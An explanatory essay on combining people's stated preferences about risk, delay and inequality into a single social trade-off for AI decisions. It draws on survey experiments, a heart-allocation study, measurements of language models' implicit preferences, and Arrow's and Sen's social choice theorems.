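# Can people's stated values be combined into one social trade-off for AI decisions?

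## What is a single social trade-off, and why would an AI system use one?

A trade-off is the amount of one good that a person would give up for a given amount of another, such as twenty dollars for an hour less of travel. A social trade-off is a similar figure for a whole population. Economists and planners have used such figures for decades, for instance when they put a price on a year of healthy life. In social choice theory, researchers study how to turn many people's preferences into one collective preference, including the conditions under which a social trade-off can exist. An AI system that recommends treatments, budgets or policies has to weigh safety against gain, the present against the future, and total benefit against its fair distribution, usually for people who disagree about all of these. One proposal is to ask people how they would make these trade-offs and combine their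 answers into a single weighting.

Suppose a city has money for one of three health programmes and asks an AI system to rank them. Vaccination would add 1,000 years of healthy life this year, with hardly any risk of failure. A new treatment has an even chance of adding 3,000 healthy years or none, so it would add 1,500 on average. Replacing lead pipes would add 1,200 healthy years, but only ten years from now and mostly in the poorest districts. The system scores each programme from 0 to 10 on four considerations. Two residents, Ana and Ben, have each told the city how much weight to give each consideration. For each resident, the system multiplies a programme's scores by that resident's weights and adds the results to get the programme's total.

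| | Average benefit | Safety | Speed | Help for the worst-off | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 4 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| New treatment | 9 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Lead pipes | 6 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| *Ana's weights* | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| *Ben's weights* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | | |

Ana ranks vaccination first, then pipes, then treatment, while Ben ranks pipes first, then treatment, then vaccination. They accept the same twelve scores, so better forecasts would not resolve their disagreement.

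### The vocabulary, in the city's numbers

Each resident's row of four numbers is a *weighting*, which sets how much each consideration counts in a decision and therefore how much of one the resident would trade for another. Ana would give up 2.5 points of average benefit for one more point of safety (0.5 divided by 0.2), while Ben would give up only a third of a point. These figures depend on the units. If the city rescored average benefit out of 100, Ana's weight on it would have to fall to a tenth of its present size, relative to the others, to express the same view. We can therefore learn very little about what somebody cares about from a weight without knowing its scale.

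A *utility function* represents numerically how good outcomes are for a person, or according to that person. The weighted total in the table is the simplest kind, but utility can also rise more and more slowly as benefits grow. Suppose Ana's utility is the square root of the number of healthy years. The new treatment then has an expected utility of half the square root of 3,000, or about 27.4, which is also the utility of 750 healthy years for certain. Vaccination ranks higher because it gives 1,000 healthy years.

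That curve expresses a *risk attitude*, which is how much of the average result a person would give up to avoid uncertainty, or to gain it. Ana would give up to half of the treatment's average of 1,500 to avoid the gamble. A resident whose utility rises in a straight line would give up nothing, and would choose the treatment over vaccination.

The *discount factor* represents patience. It is the number between 0 and 1 by which a benefit's value is multiplied for each year of delay. At 0.99, the 1,200 healthy years from the lead pipes are worth about 1,085 today, more than the 1,000 from vaccination. Lowering the factor to 0.97 reduces their value to about 885, so a small change in the factor reverses the ranking.

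*Inequality aversion* is how much total benefit a person would give up to have it shared more equally. *Integrating equity and productivity in health evaluation* (2026) suggests measuring something close to this: how much productivity gain the public would forgo to favour disadvantaged groups. A common shortcut, which *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses for payoffs in economic games, is to multiply the gap between two parties by a single coefficient and subtract the result. For example, one plan might give one district 700 healthy years and another 300, while a second plan gives each 450. With a coefficient of 0.25, the unequal plan scores 1,000 minus 100, or 900, the same as the equal plan. Someone with a higher coefficient would be willing to give up more than a tenth of the total for equality.

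### Where the numbers come from

Ana and Ben gave *stated preferences* by answering a question. The alternative is a *revealed preference*, which an observer infers from behaviour. If Ana says in a survey that she would wait ten years for the larger benefit, but always takes a smaller bonus now over a larger one next year, the two sources give different discount factors. Behaviour is stronger evidence in one way, since people bear the consequences of what they choose. But inferring preferences from behaviour requires a theory of how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the usual theory in machine learning treats people as noisy maximisers, who pick an option more often the higher its expected utility. Real people depart from that pattern systematically. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they react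 to how a question is framed. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues also object that a single utility number cannot represent values that lack a common scale.

Institutions' decisions also reveal weightings. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) presents a method for inferring them from how a government has allocated a benefit. The method distinguishes between the people who gain most and the people whose gains are given the most weight. If a nurse's visit adds two healthy days in one district and three in another, and the city sends the nurse to the first, then the city has implicitly valued a healthy day there at least 1.5 times as much as one in the second.

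An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences or weightings into one. The information it can use also depends on whether those preferences are ordinal or cardinal. *Ordinal* information is an order, such as Ana putting vaccination above the pipes. *Cardinal* information includes the size of the gaps, such as Ana putting the pipes 2.1 points below vaccination and the treatment 0.7 points below the pipes. Neither kind is enough to make an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's.

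The city runs into this as soon as it averages the two residents' totals, which gives 6.45 for the pipes, 6.25 for vaccination and 4.95 for the treatment. The pipes win because choosing them over vaccination gives Ben 2.5 more points and Ana 2.1 fewer, and the average counts their points equally. If each of Ana's points stood for a quarter more welfare than each of Ben's, vaccination would win. *Welfarist Control Design*, a 2026 paper on control systems that serve many users, gives the general lesson from social choice theory that more rules become available when they may use more comparisons of welfare between people.

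### Some weighting is always there

The city cannot avoid the quarrel by ranking the options without weights, because any procedure that turns four columns into one order settles how much each column counts. Counting all four equally is also a weighting, and it puts vaccination first with 6.5, ahead of the pipes with 5.75. If an analyst splits help for the worst-off into two columns, one for poor residents and one for chronically ill ones, enters the same scores in both, and again counts every column equally, the pipes win, 6.6 to 6.0, even though nobody has changed their mind.

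A strict order of priority, with safety first and everything else used only to break ties, is an extreme weighting in which no benefit, however large, makes up for a slightly greater risk. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) examines weighted scores and strict hierarchies in the allocation of public services. Either can lead to disparities between and within groups.

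The same thing happens in real health planning. Afane, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, built a score to rank neighbourhoods in Chicago, New York and Washington for childhood lead testing. The score is a weighted sum of lead prevalence, the share of untested children and the share of residents with public health insurance. They set the weight on prevalence at 0.5 by judgement and derived the other two from the correlation between insurance and prevalence. That correlation measures how well insurance predicts lead, not how much anyone thinks insurance should count.

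They then asked language models from late 2025 to distribute 1,000 test kits in each city, using a prompt that listed four criteria without weights. In Chicago, ChatGPT 5 in its research mode sent the most kits to Austin, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had North Lawndale and Englewood tied for the most. On average, the models' top three included 46% of the neighbourhoods ranked in the top three by the researchers' score. Afane and colleagues blame outdated data and unsupported stories about neighbourhoods, and the errors they document are real. But four criteria without weights do not determine a single correct ranking, so part of the gap may come from unstated differences in weighting.

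Direct measurements of language models support that reading. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models pairs of investments, each with an average return and a standard deviation (a measure of spread), and instructions that left the choice open. They fitted a simple formula to the choices: the average return, minus a coefficient times the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation. Every model was risk-averse, with coefficients from 0.0031 to 0.0114. By this formula, the model with the lowest coefficient would choose a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% over a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10%, while the model with the highest would choose the safer investment. A user who never mentioned risk would therefore get opposite advice from the two models. The twelve models were small or older systems,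 so the exact numbers may not apply to current ones, and the strength of the preferences shifted when the researchers added an irrelevant third option.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found implicit trade-offs on a far more sensitive subject, the value of human lives. They had GPT-4o, then a leading model, make thousands of forced choices between short descriptions of outcomes, and estimated that its choices implied a trade-off of one life in Japan for roughly ten in the United States. The model may deny any such preference when asked directly. The estimate comes from curves fitted to hypothetical choices, so it is weak evidence of how the model would allocate a real budget. It is better evidence that a ranking system can contain exchange rates its developers never set and would not defend.

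### The case for sharing one

Even if a weighting is unavoidable, each user or agency could have its own. The best-known argument for a common one comes from *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, by the computer scientists Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015). They wanted society to settle questions such as how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as one gallon of gasoline. If two activities do harm only by emitting carbon dioxide, the answer is the ratio of their emissions, which can be measured. But Conitzer and his colleagues doubted that an objective answer exists for most pairs, so they argued that a collective judgement, informed by evidence, has to supply the number.

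The argument concerns two agents. The first can cut trash but cares more about saving gasoline, and the second is in the opposite position. Neither acts, though both might prefer that both did. In an invented example, the first can avoid ten bags of trash for $12, and values each bag avoided at $1 and each gallon saved at $3. The second can save ten gallons for $12 and has the opposite values. Each declines to act because the benefit, by their own values, is $10 and the cost is $12. If both acted, each would gain $10 plus $30 minus $12, or $28. If they agree to value a bag and a gallon at $2 each, each action has a benefit of $20, which exceeds its cost, so both act and both end up better off.

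A similar waste can arise inside one government. If the roads department will spend up to $200,000 to save a healthy year and clinics will spend only up to $20,000, moving $200,000 from roads to clinics loses one healthy year and gains ten. AI systems that advise the two departments with different built-in weightings would repeat this waste in every budget round.

The argument is sound, but it does not favour every shared trade-off. Suppose both agents adopt her values. She still declines to act, but he now pays $12 for something he values at $10, so he is worse off than when they disagreed. The gain comes from a shared figure somewhere between their two views, and finding one requires an aggregation rule. *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) adds that the combined figures must be consistent with one another to guide choices among three or more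 activities, and that taking the median answer for each pair can violate this condition. The 2015 paper also acknowledges that the two agents could instead bargain over their actions and keep their separate values.

### Computing it, representing people, and having authority

Suppose the city accepts the case for a shared weighting. It still faces three separate questions: whether software can compute one, whether that weighting represents the residents, and whether it may overrule those who disagree. It is easy to mistake a yes to one for a yes to the next, but a recent study of heart transplants shows how much the answers can differ.

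Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, wanted a weighting to guide the allocation of donor hearts in the United States. They asked people to choose between two versions of the whole system, each described by six results, rather than between two patients. In one pair, the second version had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. Each answer ruled out the weightings that contradicted it, and after about 40 answers on average the procedure had converged on one weighting per person. The procedure assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the results. Without some restriction like this, the information needed to find the best outcome for even two people can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

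The average weighting put 0.37 on years of life gained per donor heart, 0.28 on survival while waiting, 0.12 on the overall transplant rate, and the remainder on two groups of disadvantaged patients and on travel distance. The computation worked in simulations with records from 2019, where a policy tuned to that weighting achieved 95% of what perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66% for the existing policy. The weightings fit individuals less closely. A participant's computed weighting correctly predicted about three quarters of that person's answers to ten further questions.

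The average may not represent the public, because it came from 26 people in academic communities, after the researchers had removed those who gave up partway. A larger and more varied sample would fix this, but people would still disagree. The average weight on patients who are hard to match for biological reasons was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few respondents cared about these patients a great deal and many hardly at all, and the average may be far from almost everyone's view.

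Authority is a harder problem still, because a larger sample would not help resolve it. Ana could accept that the city computed the average correctly from a perfect census of its residents and still ask why that average should decide which programme she gets. The city might be able to justify this by an election, a statute or a procedure she had agreed to, but not by the calculation alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that combined preferences may not track either people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. They propose that the people affected negotiate standards for each role that an AI system fills.

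The need for a single trade-off depends on how it will be used. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that people need not all receive the same trade-off when it only offers guidance to individuals, and that somebody might reasonably prefer the median of their friends' answers to that of strangers. They accept that local trade-offs bring back some of the waste that a common one was meant to remove. The city does not have that option because it can buy only one programme.

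## What do people say about risk, time and fairness, and how steady are their answers?

To build a shared weighting, the city would first have to find out how its residents feel about risk, delay and unequal shares. Researchers usually measure this by offering a person a series of choices and noting where they switch from one option to the other.

In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured attitudes to risk by asking 80,000 people in 76 countries to choose between a sure payment and a draw with an even chance of a set sum or nothing. Interviewers raised the sure payment if the person chose the draw and lowered it if they didn't, so five questions could roughly identify the payment that the person valued as much as the draw. A payment below the draw's average payout indicates risk aversion.

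The same survey measured patience by offering a choice between a payment today and a larger one in twelve months, adjusting the later payment in the same way. A person who finds 125 euros in a year as good as 100 today has a discount factor of 0.8, if the value of money rises in proportion to the amount. This method can be too coarse for the city's purposes. Offering 107.50 euros in a year against 100 today shows whether a person's factor is above or below 0.93, but the city's choice between vaccination and lead pipes depends on whether the factor is above or below about 0.98. People can also save and borrow money but not years of health, so an answer about one may not apply to the other.

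In studies of fairness, people choose between distributions. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in which two workers do a job online, after which one has $6 and the other has nothing. A third person, the *spectator*, decides whether to leave the money as it is or move some of it, and the researchers pay the workers accordingly. The spectator gains nothing either way, so selfishness cannot explain the decision.

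### A British experiment on life satisfaction

Money is an awkward measure for an AI system that has to weigh health against safety or housing. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) used life satisfaction instead, and asked the same people about risk and fairness. They recruited 300 people in the UK through the online panel Prolific in April 2025, with quotas for age, sex and party.

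Participants first read about five imaginary people, A to E, each described by career, relationships and physical fitness. A loves a well-paid job and plays sport almost every day. C finds work a little dull but can pay for essentials. E is physically unable to work and always feels lonely. Participants rated how satisfied each character would be, from 0 to 10, and the median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Because these ratings are evenly spaced, a gamble that starts from C and leads to either B or D risks a loss of two points for a gain of two.

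The personal questions were about a one-off medical decision. For example, a participant could have life C for certain or take a gamble that led to B or D. The chance of the worse outcome started at 1 in 2. Each time the participant refused, it fell, first to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to 1 in a million. Four gambles like this covered the whole range from death to life A.

In the societal questions, participants took the role of a policymaker. One policy gave everybody the same life, and the other made some people better off and some worse off. Participants read in the instructions that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would be among the better off or the worse off. This setup comes from John Rawls's veil of ignorance.

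The researchers turned each answer into a ratio, the utility lost in the worse outcome divided by the utility gained in the better one. A ratio of 1 means that losses and gains of the same size count equally. At the switching point the two sides of the gamble balance, so if *p* is the chance of the worse outcome, *p* times the loss equals (1 − *p*) times the gain, and the ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p*. For somebody who refused at 1 in 2 and accepted at 1 in 5, the researchers put the switching point at about 0.32, which gives a ratio of 2.2. The ratio is 6.1 for somebody who accepted only at 1 in 10, and 30.6 for somebody who accepted only at 1 in 100.

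In every gamble between living states, the median ratio was 2.2 for personal decisions and 6.1 for societal ones. The typical participant therefore required odds one step lower when other people's lives were involved. When the worse outcome was death, the median stayed at 2.2 for personal decisions but rose to 30.6 for societal ones, and some participants rejected any policy that carried a risk of death. The estimated utility curves so rise steeply from the worst outcomes and flatten towards the best. With death excluded, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality in society.

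Cooper and colleagues also report that 73% of participants were more averse to societal inequality than to personal risk. That figure may be too high, because the column heading in their results reads "greater than or equal to", and ties are likely with so few steps. The median aversion was still higher for societal inequality than for personal risk. A more serious problem is that every participant answered the personal questions first, so practice, fatigue or growing caution could explain some of the difference. An unequal policy also imposes losses on other people, so someone who minds only those losses would give the same answers to the societal questions as someone who minds only the inequality.

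The most surprising result is that participants' inequality aversion was almost uncorrelated with their politics, which the researchers measured on a left–right scale using five questions from the British Social Attitudes Survey. The correlation was −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest this may be because questions about life satisfaction, unlike questions about money, don't bring people's economic loyalties to mind, and because the scenarios never mentioned the current state of the country.

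With about 270 usable answers, the margin of error on the 87% is roughly four percentage points, small enough to conclude that a large majority of people like these participants lean towards equality. The 95% interval for the correlation with politics runs from about −0.17 to 0.07, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one. Comparisons between parties are much less reliable, since only 37 participants supported Reform UK and 22 the Greens. All of these margins assume random sampling, but people who answer surveys for an online panel may differ from other people in ways that quotas for age, sex and party do not correct.

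Participants' answers varied widely, even though they were not linked to politics. The middle half had societal ratios between 1.8 and 13.7. In the original choice, the least averse quarter would accept a policy that made more than a third of the population two points worse off and everybody else two points better off. The most averse quarter would reject it if more than about 7% were made worse off. Cooper and colleagues propose that decision-makers build on shared intuitions about fairness in well-being, but their participants agree only on the direction of the trade-off, and setting a weighting also requires a specific amount.

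The study also shows how much the method of combining answers can matter. The researchers calculated what level of life satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual spread in the UK, where the mean is 7.45. This level was 6.53 when they used the mean of participants' societal curves and 5.69 when they used the median curve. Switching from the mean to the median nearly doubles the apparent sacrifice for equality, from 0.92 points to 1.76, although participants' answers are the same.

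### How attitudes vary within and between countries

The 76-country survey is far stronger evidence of how attitudes to risk and time vary than any single national sample. Interviewers questioned representative samples, typically of about 1,000 people per country, using sums of money scaled to local incomes. Falk and colleagues found that the ten most patient countries are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, and that willingness to take risks is highest on average in sub-Saharan Africa. Patience differs significantly between 83% of country pairs, and risk taking between 78%.

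Only 13.5% of the variation in patience and 9.0% of the variation in risk taking is between countries. The rest is between people in the same country, so giving each country its own weighting would leave most of the disagreement in place. Average patience in the United States, Canada and Australia is almost one standard deviation higher than in South America, one of the largest regional gaps in the survey. But if patience followed a bell curve in both regions, a randomly chosen South American would still be more patient than a randomly chosen person from those three countries about a quarter of the time.

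The survey cannot supply the weightings directly. Its patience score combines the money choices with people's own ratings of their willingness to wait, and the researchers then rescaled it so that the world average is zero. The score can show that one person is more patient than another, but not that either has a discount factor of 0.97. The survey also asks how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros people would donate, which measures altruism rather than inequality aversion.

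The best international evidence on fairness comes from the spectator experiment in *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025). More than 65,000 people in 60 countries took part, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *Luck or merit?*. Each spectator decided whether to move money between two workers in one of three situations: a lottery had decided who got $6, the more productive worker had earned it, or a lottery had decided and half of any money moved would be lost.

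The researchers scored each decision with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when both workers get the same and 1 when one of them gets everything. In Almås, Cappelen and colleagues' 2020 draft of *Fairness Across the World*, the average score was 0.26 higher when inequality came from merit instead of luck, but only 0.05 higher when redistribution was costly. *A global geography of justice*, a column in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, summarises the 2025 version and gives averages of 0.37 for luck and 0.68 for merit, so the effect of merit may be closer to 0.31. In both versions, the source of an inequality has at least five times as much effect as the cost of removing it.

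The formula from the city's example doesn't allow for this, because it multiplies the gap between two districts by a fixed coefficient. In the model that Almås and colleagues use, each spectator has an idea of the fair payment for the worker who got nothing, and dislikes departures from it. A *meritocrat* accepts inequality due to performance but not to luck, so the payment they consider fair depends on the cause of the gap. An *egalitarian* wants equal shares in both cases, and a *libertarian* accepts the inequality in both. No single coefficient on the size of the gap can describe the meritocrat, who would split $6 equally between the workers after a lottery but let the winner keep it all after a contest.

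About half of people worldwide are meritocrats, some 30% are egalitarians and just under 20% are libertarians, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The researchers count those who accept inequality from luck as libertarians and those who equalise earnings from merit as egalitarians, and treat the remainder as meritocrats. Each spectator saw only one situation, so the researchers can estimate how common each view is in a population but not which view a particular person holds. They also cannot tell whether the egalitarians are the patient people or the cautious ones, which they would need to know to build a complete weighting for each resident.

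National averages are far apart. Norwegian spectators left the least inequality and Chinese spectators the most, as Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, explains in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*. But an average doesn't show the mixture of views within a country, and countries with different averages can still overlap a good deal. Almås and colleagues report that Norway and the United States have similar shares of meritocrats and differ mainly because Norway has more egalitarians and the United States more libertarians. *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, an earlier comparison by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, found that people in the two countries differ in their views of fairness but not in the importance they give to efficiency.

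The fairness experiments suggest another explanation for the lack of a link with politics in Britain. Attitudes to redistribution depend on what people think caused the inequality as well as on what they consider fair, and the British vignettes gave no reason why A thrives and E struggles. Left and right might agree about unexplained gaps in well-being but disagree once someone attributes them to effort or luck. An AI system that applied the inequality aversion from the British answers to a dispute about welfare or taxes would be using a figure that leaves out much of what people disagree about.

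### Asking again, and asking differently

All of these surveys treat an answer as a measurement of something the person already had in mind. One way to check this is to ask the same people again. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. They repeated the same cases in ten sessions over two weeks and varied only the order. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, though individuals differed widely. Answers were less stable when participants took longer and found the decision harder.

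Changes in wording can have much larger effects. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people. Asked to choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% of participants chose the certain option. Another group saw the same options described in terms of deaths, either 400 for certain or a one-in-three chance of none, and only 22% chose the certain option. The public would therefore appear risk-averse in a survey that used the first wording and risk-seeking in one that used the second.

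The starting point also matters, and it may have distorted the best-known result of the 60-country study. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, suspected that Chinese spectators had left the money alone because they were reluctant to interfere, not because they approved of the outcome. They ran the experiment with students at elite universities in China and France. Half of the spectators started with a split of 12 units for the winner and none for the loser, and half with a split of 7 and 5. In both cases, the Chinese students kept the initial split more often than the French. Among those who changed it, the Chinese students distinguished between luck and merit, and when the split started at 12 and 0, they gave the loser about as much as the French did.

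This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Sincere libertarians would also leave both splits alone, so excluding everyone who did so removes them along with people reluctant to change a split. Belguise and colleagues have some further support for their reading, because keeping the initial split was particularly common among Chinese students from working-class and farming families and absent among those whose families had closer ties to private business. They interpret this as a difference in how entitled people feel to change things. The students are not representative of either country, but the result is a good reason not to read China's high score as simple approval of inequality.

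Some changes to a survey do not alter the answers. Cooper and colleagues randomly assigned people to rate the five lives either before or after the gambles, and found no systematic difference in attitudes to risk. Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024), in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, asked 213 people to choose between hypothetical AI models that satisfied different definitions of fairness. One definition, for example, requires the model's positive predictions to be wrong equally often for each racial group. Each participant considered one of three uses: predicting who needs intensive care, controlling access to medical devices or detecting fraudulent rent payments. The type of mistake people saw as dangerous differed between these uses, but the definition of fairness they preferred hardly did. This could reflect a firm principle, or people may not have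 connected an abstract definition with its consequences, in which case their steady answers do not prove that they held a considered view.

### Noise, or an answer made up on the spot

One possible explanation for the instability is that people have real preferences but report them with some error. Ana might have a settled view of how much safety matters, but on a given day her answer is a little above or below it. If the errors are unrelated to one another and as likely to be high as low, they cancel out in a large sample, so the average is reliable even though individual answers are not.

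Even on this reading, a larger sample does not remove the effect of errors in yes-or-no answers, because those errors do not cancel out. If 80% of people truly prefer one option and one answer in ten flips at random, the survey will report 74%, however many people it includes. Noise also makes people look more different from one another than they are. If 40% of the variation in measured patience were noise, that noise would almost vanish from the country averages, so the share of real variation that lies between countries would be 22.5% rather than 13.5%. Most of the disagreement would still be within countries, but there would be less of it. Asking each person the same question several times would let researchers estimate the noise and correct for it.

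On the other reading, many people have no preference about such questions until somebody asks, and they construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. The average of their answers then has no underlying preference to approach. If half of a sample reads Tversky and Kahneman's first wording and half reads the second, about 47% will choose the certain option, and a different split will change that figure. Surveying a million people would only make the estimate for a particular mixture of wordings more precise.

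Random changes when people answer the same question twice fit the first reading, but large shifts in a predictable direction are harder to explain as noise. Still, the answers can't be wholly invented, because they are related to how people live. Falk and colleagues found that people with higher patience scores are more likely to save, and that people more willing to take risks are more likely to be self-employed and to smoke, with similar patterns in almost all countries. In the British study, people who accepted more risk for themselves also accepted more for society, with a correlation of 0.62. Surveys are probably fairly good at showing which people are more cautious or patient than others, but much worse at measuring how cautious or patient people are, and a social trade-off depends on that level.

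Some researchers try to recover the level by correcting for known biases. People tend to treat very small probabilities as larger than they are, which would make the British participants look more cautious than they are. When Cooper and colleagues adjusted for this, using typical values from an earlier experiment, the largest sacrifice for equality fell from 1.76 points to 0.74. The adjustment is an extrapolation, since nobody had measured the distortion for probabilities below 1 in 100. It also requires somebody to decide that the public's caution is an error. Cooper and colleagues are uneasy about this, and call it a bold claim that a statistical model describes voters' preferences better than the voters do.

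Slow changes call for different treatment, because they may be changes of mind. Almås and colleagues describe research in which people who had been unemployed became less willing to let others keep their earnings, and a randomised trial in which attending pre-school made children more egalitarian. Correcting for such changes would be a mistake, but they mean that a weighting based on this year's survey will gradually go out of date.

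In practice, the city needs to know whether its ranking survives a change of wording. It could describe the same programmes in terms of years gained and years lost, vary which one appears as the current plan, and put some of the questions to the same residents a month later. If the lead pipes come first every time, changes in the weights hardly matter. But if vaccination comes first under one wording and the pipes under another, the choice of programme depends on how the questionnaire was written.

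## What do the general theorems about combining preferences allow?

Even if the city has asked its questions in several ways and trusts the answers, it still needs a rule for combining them. Two theorems from the 1950s limit the choice of rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved one about rankings, and the economist John Harsanyi proved the other about utility functions that describe how people choose between gambles.

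### A majority that goes round in a circle

The obvious rule is to compare the programmes two at a time and follow the majority. Ana's order was vaccination, pipes, treatment, and Ben's was pipes, treatment, vaccination. Suppose a third resident, Cara, ranks the treatment first, then vaccination, then the pipes. A majority then prefers vaccination to the pipes (Ana and Cara), the pipes to the treatment (Ana and Ben), and the treatment to vaccination (Ben and Cara). Whichever programme the city picks, two of the three residents would prefer the same alternative.

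Voting in rounds hides the problem without solving it. If the first vote is between vaccination and the pipes, vaccination wins but then loses to the treatment. If the first vote is between the pipes and the treatment, vaccination wins in the end, and if it is between the treatment and vaccination, the pipes win. An official who sets the order of the votes can therefore get any of the three results.

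The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They count against majority voting, but another rule might avoid them. In a *Borda count*, each resident gives three points to their first choice, two to the second and one to the third. Here every programme gets six points, and the resulting three-way tie is a consistent ranking. Arrow listed properties that a good rule should have and proved that no rule has them all.

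### Arrow's theorem

The theorem concerns procedures that start from each person's ranking of the options, with ties allowed, and produce a ranking for the group. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), there are five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result always ranks all the options from better to worse, possibly with ties, and never forms a cycle.
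- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always matches, whatever the others prefer.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

If there are at least three options and at least two people (but not infinitely many), no procedure meets all five.

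The Borda count violates independence. Suppose Ben changes his mind about the treatment and moves it below vaccination. Vaccination now gets seven points, the pipes six and the treatment five. Nobody has changed how they rank vaccination against the pipes, yet vaccination now beats the pipes instead of tying with them. Ben, who wants the pipes, would do better to lie and keep vaccination at the bottom of his list.

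One reason to want independence is that it limits people's opportunities to gain by lying about their preferences, but it is also the most disputed of the five conditions. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would require the public's ranking of Gore against Bush to ignore what voters thought of Nader, who was also on the ballot. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that voters' views of Nader were relevant to that ranking.

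Weakening the other conditions helps less than one might hope. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if the city requires only that its strict preferences never form a chain that contradicts itself, and lets ties be inconsistent, power passes to a small group. The city must follow the small group's members when they agree, and each of them can veto any strict preference.

Dropping unrestricted domain works in some cases. If residents were voting on how much to spend on pipes, each might have a favourite amount and like other amounts less the further they were from it. With an odd number of such voters, majority voting gives a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favourite first. But this pattern requires that, among any three options, at least one is nobody's last choice. The city's vote doesn't fit, because each programme is last on somebody's list. Programmes that differ in risk,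 delay and fairness at once also have no natural order. Cycles are still fairly rare in practice, and 37 studies covering 265 real elections found 25 cycles.

Some researchers apply the theorem to considerations instead of people. If the city's AI system had only the programmes' rankings on safety, speed and the other considerations, the same five conditions would apply. The philosopher Susan Hurley replied that a consideration, unlike a resident, can rank a given set of programmes in only one way, so the procedure need not handle every combination of rankings. Her reply is good for a single decision, but weaker for a system that will apply the same procedure to thousands of different sets of programmes.

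### Adding strength of preference

Arrow left out how strongly people prefer things because he thought it meaningless to add one person's utility to another's. Many economists at the time agreed. In *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), Amartya Sen traces this view to the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins persuaded the profession that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Economists had previously compared people's gains and losses, and without those comparisons they had little more information to use than votes.

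In 1970 Sen replaced the rankings in Arrow's framework with utility functions. A city that adds up residents' utilities gives up independence as Arrow stated it, because its ranking of vaccination and the pipes depends on how strongly each resident prefers one to the other, as well as on which one they prefer. The city can keep a looser version, in which its ranking of two options depends only on everyone's utilities for those two. It can also keep Arrow's other four conditions.

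But Sen also found that knowing the strength of each person's preferences is not enough. Suppose the gaps between Ana's utilities are meaningful, but nobody can compare them with Ben's. The city could then multiply her utilities by any positive number and add any constant without losing information. This could turn her 7.5 for vaccination and 5.4 for the pipes into 100 and 99, or into any other pair of numbers with the larger one first. So her utilities for any two programmes show only which one she prefers. Her utility for a third programme would show how large the gap is relative to her other gaps, but independence doesn't allow the city to use it. Arrow's impossibility therefore returns, and the city has to drop the ban on interpersonal comparisons to avoid it.

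*Welfarist Control Design* sets out which rules each kind of comparison allows if the rules must also satisfy the Pareto principle and the looser independence condition, and tiny changes in utility must not cause jumps in the ranking.

| What the city can compare | Rules it can use |
|---|---|
| Only gaps within each resident's own utilities | Follow one resident |
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Judge each programme by one position, such as the worst-off or the median resident |
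| The size of gains and losses between residents | Add up utilities, with weights |
| Gains, losses and levels of utility | Add up utilities and adjust for inequality |

A city that cannot compare residents' utilities has one more option. It can use a fixed fallback that everyone considers worse than any of the programmes, and multiply the residents' gains over it. If Ana and Ben both give the fallback a utility of 0, the pipes score 5.4 times 7.5, or 40.5, and vaccination scores 37.5. Multiplying Ana's utilities by ten multiplies both scores by ten, so the pipes still win, and the city doesn't need to compare Ana's utilities with Ben's. But the choice of fallback can change the winner. If Ana rates the fallback at 4.5 and Ben rates it at 0, vaccination wins by 15 to 6.75.

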